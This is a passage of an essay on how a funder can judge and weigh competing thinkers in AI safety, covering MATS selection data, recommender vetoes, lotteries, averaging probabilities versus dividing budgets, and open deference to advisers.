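The fellowship is a longer trial. At the end of the main programme, fellows can apply for at least six more months of funding, and MATS decides partly on their mentors' evaluations. A mentor who has watched someone abandon a bad idea or ignore an awkward result knows things no application form would reveal. But in recent cohorts, about 80% of the fellows who applied for the extension got it. If 80% of people pass a test, passing it can multiply someone's chance of being sound by at most 1 / 0.8, or 1.25. The officer should therefore ask the mentor what she saw and ignore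 the fact that the fellow got the extension.

Trial work favours people with free time, especially if it is unpaid. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who spent 31 hours on the process, including nine interviews in one week. Someone with a demanding job or small children might not have finished. The applicant also concluded that experience close to a mentor's interests mattered much more than other kinds.

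The officer could pay both applicants for a two-day trial with answers he can check. A laboratory might agree to describe 16 experiments that it has finished but not published, and the applicants could predict the results and explain their reasons. Like any short record, 16 predictions would reveal only a large difference in skill. The trial would also test the applicants' understanding of current AI systems and not their views on catastrophe, but he would have the scores the same week.

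### Letting one judge decide

A committee that averages its members' ratings tends to choose people whom everyone finds acceptable. If one of four judges gives an applicant a 10 and the others give her a 4, she averages 5.5, well below the 7 that MATS usually required. A funder can avoid this by giving each recommender a separate budget, as the grantmaking site Manifund does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder of AI safety work, has recommenders value applications separately. Its method favours projects that one recommender loves over projects that they all merely like.

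In the screening example, if the foundation accepts anyone who passes either of two independent panels, it keeps 48 of the 50 sound applicants instead of 32. But it also accepts 342 others, so only 12% of the people it funds are sound. That may be acceptable for a $5,000 grant to write up an idea, but it would not be for a project that could do serious harm, such as publishing a method for getting round an AI's safeguards. If each of five recommenders has an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving such a project, the chance that at least one does is 67%, so the foundation should give every recommender a veto over grants like that.

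### Hiding names and waiting a year

The foundation could hide applicants' names from the judges, which would reduce the advantage that famous authors have in peer review. It could also have each judge score a proposal before learning who wrote it, then let him change the score and give a reason. Comparing the two scores would show how much the name influenced him. Judges might still recognise some of the authors, as reviewers did at NeurIPS.

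MATS at first withheld the names of the advisers who rated potential mentors, hoping they would be more honest about colleagues. One reader of its post on mentor selection objected that summary statistics about unnamed advisers gave outsiders almost nothing to check, and that even a partial list would help. MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers but kept their individual ratings private. This seems a reasonable compromise, since outsiders can now see which kinds of researcher did the judging and advisers can still give a powerful colleague a low rating.

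Judging work after a delay removes a different source of error. Once a year, LessWrong's members nominate, review and vote on posts from the previous year. By then, the excitement has died down and readers know which ideas they have used. An individual can do something similar with Dahlgren's test of returning to a piece after some months. A post that got many votes in its first week and few in the review was probably more exciting than useful. However, people can review only what they remember, so a post that everyone overlooked the first time will probably be overlooked again. Most of the voters also belong to the same community that first voted on the posts, and a belief that they all share can easily survive for a year.

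### Judges who pick people like themselves

Critics of all these methods suspect that judges mostly choose people who think as they do. The MATS mentor figures don't support the simplest version of this suspicion, because the advisers who worked on interpretability evidently didn't favor applicants from their own field. Half of the 12 advisers worked on interpretability, and half worked on controlling or attacking AI systems (some did both). Yet MATS accepted 7 of the 24 applicants in interpretability (29%), compared with 11 of the 18 in oversight and control (61%).

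But people in different specialities can still share a worldview. All of the advisers came from the community that worries about existential risk. The programme also scored applicants on how they prioritised AI risks, according to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* found that a reference from an AI safety organisation predicted better than any other kind whether mentors would rank an applicant. A programme that trains people to reduce catastrophic risk has good reasons to choose fellows who care about it, but the officer shouldn't treat its alumni as an independent sample of opinion on how large the risk is.

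Open Philanthropy faced the same objection before its contest began. A reader asked for a broader panel because the funder's staff held strong and unusual views about AI. Schukraft replied on the Open Philanthropy (2023) announcement that he also worried about groupthink. He expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview, and feared that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone else because they didn't know the conventions it was written in. The organisers had considered outside judges but used employees.

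Judges from opposed camps would help, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. The foundation could pair someone who works on catastrophic risk with someone who thinks the risk is exaggerated, and fund applicants whom both rate highly. That rule alone would favour people who avoid the contested questions, so each judge should also be able to fund one person over the other judge's objections.

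The foundation could make some of the awards by lottery, as happens with some exploratory grants for health research in New Zealand. If judges can't reliably tell the applicant in 100th place from the one in 140th, drawing lots between them loses little and stops a preference the judges share from settling every close case. One reader commented on Thomas-Walters's post that it was unfair that the best applicant might miss out through bad luck. Another suggested announcing the rules in advance and giving the losers a certificate saying they had reached the draw. The foundation could answer the first objection by giving awards to the clear favourites without a draw. But a lottery can't help someone the judges dismissed at the start, because they still decide who gets into the draw.

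A lottery also creates the comparison group that the 17 programmes lack. Suppose MATS filled 60 of its places by drawing from 150 applicants near the cutoff, then counted how many winners and losers were working in the field two years later. One draw would reliably detect a difference of about 23 percentage points, and three draws a difference of about 13. Kidd doubts the knowledge would justify a lottery. He expects human-level AI within a few years, and says volunteer mentors would object to fellows they hadn't chosen.

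Publishing the judges' reasons is an easier remedy. ARC described the main types of proposal it had received and the counterexample to each, so entrants could see why their ideas had failed and argue if they disagreed. Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes, a contest for ideas about what else it should fund, seem to have found newcomers, since one reader of *Cause Exploration Prizes* was struck by how many of the people it honoured were new to the forum. But another reader complained that the organisers gave no specific reasons even for the first prize. Without reasons, an outsider can't tell whether the judges saw merit in the newcomers' work or just liked their conclusions.

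## Acting on several thinkers who cannot be ranked

Suppose the foundation officer has read the papers, checked the records and called the referees, and still can't say which of his two applicants has sounder views. He has to spend the money anyway. He could average their probabilities and act on the result, pick one applicant and follow her advice, or ask each how she would spend the money and divide it between their plans.

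### Averaging the probabilities

Lewis's argument about the oak tree favours averaging, which works well for a single question that everyone has studied from the same evidence. But if people have seen different evidence, averaging can move the answer in the wrong direction. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum imagines a woman and a man who both start by giving a claim odds of 1 to 6. Her evidence raises her odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. His evidence, which is separate from hers, raises his to 1 to 2, or 33%. Averaging gives 50%, so she would become less confident after hearing his estimate. But his evidence tripled his odds, so it should triple hers too, to 6 to 1, or 86%.

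Richard Ngo, who argued with Garfinkel about Yudkowsky's record, complains instead that most decisions depend on several questions at once. In his example, one adviser thinks a student will very likely get into MIT and regret going, while another thinks he will almost certainly be rejected but would love it there. If these chances are 90% and 10%, each adviser gives him a 9% chance of getting in and being happy. If the student averages their answers to each question, he gets a 50% chance of admission and a 50% chance of enjoying it, or a 25% chance of both. He would then work hard on an application that neither adviser thinks is worth much effort.

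He could avoid this mistake by averaging only their final estimates of how much good each option would do. But then whoever claims the highest stakes tends to determine his choice. Suppose the officer gives someone's view only 1% of his trust, but she says her project would do 1,000 times as much good as any other. Its expected value is still about ten times that of its rivals, so it gets the whole budget. *The Train to Crazy Town*, which discusses uncertainty between moral theories and other worldviews, suggests that putting everything into the option with the highest expected value may suit an ideal agent but is too risky for the rest of us.

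### Following one person

If the officer follows one applicant, he at least gets a plan that somebody has thought through, whereas combining single answers from several thinkers can produce a plan that none of them would defend. Rohin Shah pointed out that Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom would justify moving nearly all biosecurity money to AI. Ngo replied that Yudkowsky also seems to think extra money for AI safety achieves very little, so anyone who adopts the first opinion should adopt the second. Shah answered that Yudkowsky's view does favour some expensive projects, such as paying influential people millions to spend a week studying the arguments.

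Following one person depends on choosing the right one, which the officer has just failed to do. A 2026 essay, *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, half-jokingly considers assigning a forecaster to each face of a die, rolling it, and planning a career around that forecaster's date for advanced AI. This approach has some merit for a student who can have only one supervisor and wants to learn one way of thinking properly, but it is harder to defend for the officer, who could easily hedge.

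### Dividing the money

Ngo proposes combining policies instead of beliefs. Each thinker works out what to do from her own worldview, the connected assumptions behind her answers. The officer then gives each policy a share of the budget based on how useful he expects that thinker's advice to be. Ngo compares this to a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, and the worldviews the officer trusts more get more votes. Delegates save their votes for the decisions they care about most and give way on the rest.

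Splitting the money works well because the first part of a budget usually does more good than the last. Suppose the good a plan does grows with the square root of its budget, so that four times the money does twice the good. Half the budget then does 71% as much good as all of it. Even an applicant who thinks the other's plan is worthless should prefer half the money to a coin toss for all of it, because the coin toss would do only 50% as much good on average as the full budget.

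If the officer can't split his grant, he can look for a project that both applicants value. Suppose each thinks the other's favourite project would do 10% as much good as her own. By each applicant's estimate, a coin toss between the two favourites would do 55% as much good, on average, as funding her own. If both think that testing new AI models for dangerous abilities would do 70% as much good as their own favourite, both should prefer it to the coin toss. The officer can then fund the testing without deciding whether one applicant's idea of "good" is worth more than the other's.

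One reader called Ngo's approach totally the wrong direction because it treats each thinker as a black box. He argued that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, so the officer should examine those claims, find where they conflict, and admit it if he can't tell which one is wrong. Ngo agreed that this works better when it's possible, but said that broad worldviews still clash. An environmentalist and a free-market economist may each know little about the other's subject and still be sure that the details will prove them right. By the end, the reader thought that he and Ngo might mostly agree. The officer has time to examine a few claims, but probably not two entire worldviews.

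### How much the weights matter

Ngo and Shah debated how much people's exact level of trust in Yudkowsky matters, using the example of an organisation that would help him work more effectively. Ngo said the organisation's value depended mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research were right. He supposed that Yudkowsky gave this a 90% chance, while he himself gave it 10%.

A funder who ignores Yudkowsky values the project at 0.1, where 1 is its value if the claims are certainly true. A second funder thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be, so she halves his 90% to 45%. She gives this corrected view 30% of the weight:

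0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

She therefore values the project about twice as highly as the first funder does. Ngo considers that a small difference, because a grant-maker's other uncertainties are usually much larger. If she gave the corrected view 20% of the weight, she would get 0.17, and if she gave it 40%, she would get 0.24. She would fund the project at either weight if her cutoff were 0.15, but only at 40% if it were 0.2.

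Shah called this a crazy way to compare projects. He gave the example of two people who think it 70% and 50% likely that supporters of deworming programmes are right. The ratio between them is only 1.4, but it leaves out how much better than cash transfers deworming would be if the supporters were right. Ngo's calculation has the same gap. If Yudkowsky also thought that success would do 100 times as much good as Ngo thought it would, the second funder's figure would become

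0.3 × 0.45 × 100 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 13.57

which is about 136 times the first funder's. Shah guessed that his and Yudkowsky's real estimates for this example differed by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. But he knew Yudkowsky's figures only second-hand, and Ngo doubted them.

Shah seems right about the calculation, but his objection is weaker against dividing the budget. Under that rule, someone with 30% of the weight gets 30% of the money, however high she says the stakes are. Ngo counts this as an advantage, and Shah agreed that the rule was a reasonable way to defer. He still thought the weights mattered, since cutting someone's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget. For a funder with $1 million, that is $200,000, while a change of two percentage points moves only $20,000. The officer needs to know roughly how far to trust each applicant, but doesn't need an exact ranking.

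They also disagreed about where the weights should come from. Ngo would base them on how well a person's past advice would have worked out, because someone can predict AI progress very well and still not know what to do about it. Shah scored past advice 7 out of 10 as a guide to a person's future usefulness, but 1 out of 10 for how easily anyone could judge it. He scored people's stated beliefs 3 and 5 on the same two measures. These scores were guesses, but they explain why people keep judging advisers by their predictions.

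### Choices that cannot be divided

The officer has no halfway option when a choice can't be undone. Suppose someone asks him to pay for publishing a method that finds holes in AI safeguards. The worried applicant gives a 50% chance that publication would do serious harm, and the sceptic gives 0.1%. If the harm would be 100 times as large as the benefit, publishing is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. As with their estimates of catastrophe, averaging gives 25% or 3%, depending on the method. Both are above 1%, so he should refuse. With the ordinary average, publication would look worthwhile only if he gave the worried applicant less than 2% of the weight.

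So he may not need a precise ranking for an irreversible choice either, provided the harm one side fears is large enough. But if the harm would be only three times as large as the benefit, the break-even chance is 25%. That is so close to the ordinary average that a small change in the weights could reverse his decision. If he used the geometric mean instead, he would publish. In a case this close, he should wait if he can, or look for a version of the project that he could stop.

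Dividing the money also fails when the two plans undo each other. If one applicant wants to campaign for a ban on the largest AI training runs and the other wants to campaign against it, giving $500,000 to each could leave the law unchanged and waste $1 million. The officer could instead get both to agree to leave the law alone and spend the money elsewhere. Ngo admits that delegates might threaten each other, and that the best bargains require the two sides to understand each other very well, which is the work the officer was trying to avoid. But he expects simple bargains made in good faith to work well enough.

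### Who gets a vote

The officer has to decide which thinkers to count before he can average their views or divide money between their plans. In the publication example, including the worried applicant at all mattered much more than whether she got 20% or 40% of the weight. The essayist who wrote about timelines once thought it best to defer to experts, but later decided that this advice was incomplete.

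Choosing which experts to defer to requires an opinion about what makes a good judge. People who follow superforecasters trust track records, and those who follow the heads of AI companies trust inside information. As *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines* puts it, "There exists no neutral deferring." The essay recommends "mindful deferring", which means learning enough of the arguments to see why the experts believe what they do. This doesn't require working out timelines from scratch, which the essay says would fail, often more badly than deferring.

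The officer can apply this by writing down why each person is on his list. If he finds he included three people because they think like him, he can replace one before adjusting the weights.

### Saying whom one follows

Benson-Tilsen, who had warned that deference can build up like fame, returned to the subject in *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). When people asked him in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave a long technical justification. He now wishes he had said that it was mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it, it seemed interesting, and he himself knew maths. The technical reasons were true, but they hid how many people had made the same choice because of Yudkowsky. He thinks that, partly as a result, the field put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI.

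He thinks people can do less damage by being open about their deference, and suggests several ways in *Tools for deferring gracefully*:

- Someone who hasn't studied a question can say so and direct critics to the person she follows. Listeners should accept this as a respectable answer.
- She can say what would make her stop trusting that person, such as visible errors or a false credential, even if she couldn't follow an argument about the subject itself.
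- She should treat the person she follows as a steward of her judgement, whom she can dismiss, and keep track of how well that person does.
- She can look for a weaker claim that she is able to judge herself. For example, the officer can leave the chance of catastrophe unsettled if he would fund accident reporting at either applicant's figure.

Wei Dai, a long-standing member of LessWrong, objected to Yudkowsky as an example. He listed what he saw as mistakes in Yudkowsky's strategy, including the belief that a small team could win a race to build AI while also taking the time to make it safe. Dai said the mistakes had seemed obvious at the time and that he had argued against them. He thought people planning careers in AI safety could have become experts on these questions first. Benson-Tilsen replied that each question could take a whole career and that a beginner couldn't master them all.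 He also said he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less.

Dai's challenge seems fair for people who are committing themselves for decades, since six months spent checking the main assumptions is only a little over 1% of a forty-year career. But most people can't spare six months for every question they need answered. Being open about following Yudkowsky wouldn't have corrected the mistakes Dai lists, because people would still have been following him, though it would have let a funder see that a hundred people were all repeating one person's opinion.

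The simplest safeguard is to report your independent impression separately from your all-things-considered view, and to name anyone who changed it. A researcher might say, "My own guess is 2045, but I plan around 2035 because I trust Cotra's work." A listener can then count 2045 as her evidence and attribute the ten-year difference to Cotra. This slows an information cascade because people no longer hide their own evidence when they agree with others. Suppose two researchers say that a safety method works because it passed their tests. A third can agree with them but add that it failed her own test. A fourth whose test also failed then knows of two results on each side, so she has no reason to defer to the majority.

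*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, the 2022 post that announced the survey of whom forum users followed, suggests that everyone's timelines might come from the same ten or so people. One reader of the post recalled more than a dozen people telling him in 2018 that AI would soon pass some threshold. When he asked a couple of them why, they said they knew a lot of clever people who thought so, and the belief traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but the others' agreement had added no evidence beyond his own opinion.

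Naming sources also helps people notice when a source has changed their mind or started following somebody else. Many forum users followed Ajeya Cotra in 2022. She has since said that she defers heavily on timelines to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who have more hands-on experience with the latest AI, so anyone who still follows her on timelines is largely following them.

People may find it hard to separate the two views. Another reader of the same post warned that someone who hears technical reasons for an early date may think she is judging the reasons when she is just trusting the speaker. She also hears only the reasons the speaker chose to give. Her "independent" impression may therefore be partly the speaker's, but if she reports it, listeners can still ask where it came from.

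### Researchers, funders and officials

How much someone should defer also depends on her job. A researcher looking for new ideas can help her field by working on something most of her colleagues consider unpromising. Suppose ten researchers agree that one approach to making AI safe has a 30% chance of working and another has a 10% chance, and that five people are enough to test either one. If all ten work on the first approach, the field has a 30% chance of success. If five of them work on the second instead, and the chances are independent, there is a 37% chance that at least one approach works (1 − 0.7 × 0.9). A researcher can therefore accept her colleagues' probabilities and still work on a different approach.

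Funders have more reason to defer, because their results depend on having accurate beliefs and they can spread money over several views. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues for planning across the whole range of expert timelines instead of choosing one expert. Ord puts Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, at the late end of that range. Erdil's median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. One reader of *Broad Timelines* agreed with much of this, but thought most people should still focus on preparing for early dates, partly because that work is more neglected and can do more good.

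A funder can use both arguments. Suppose she thinks AI is equally likely to come early or late, but expects each dollar to do twice as much good if it comes early and she has prepared for that. If doubling the money for one kind of work always adds the same amount of good, she should divide the budget in proportion to probability times usefulness, with two thirds for early dates and one third for late ones.

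An official may also have to defer because of the rules of her job. In *Deferring*, Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes deferring to someone because they probably know better from deferring because they have the authority to decide. Suppose the law lets an official approve a new AI model only if a scientific panel puts the chance of serious harm below 5%. The panel says 10%, but she thinks it is 1%. She should refuse approval, since companies and courts need to be able to rely on the rule. But she doesn't have to believe the panel's estimate, and she should record her own so that nobody later takes her refusal as independent support for the panel's.

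Cotton-Barratt also warns that deferring to a better judge can produce a worse decision if that judge lacks important facts. If the official knows the company changed its safeguards last week, she should tell the panel and ask for a new estimate before signing anything.
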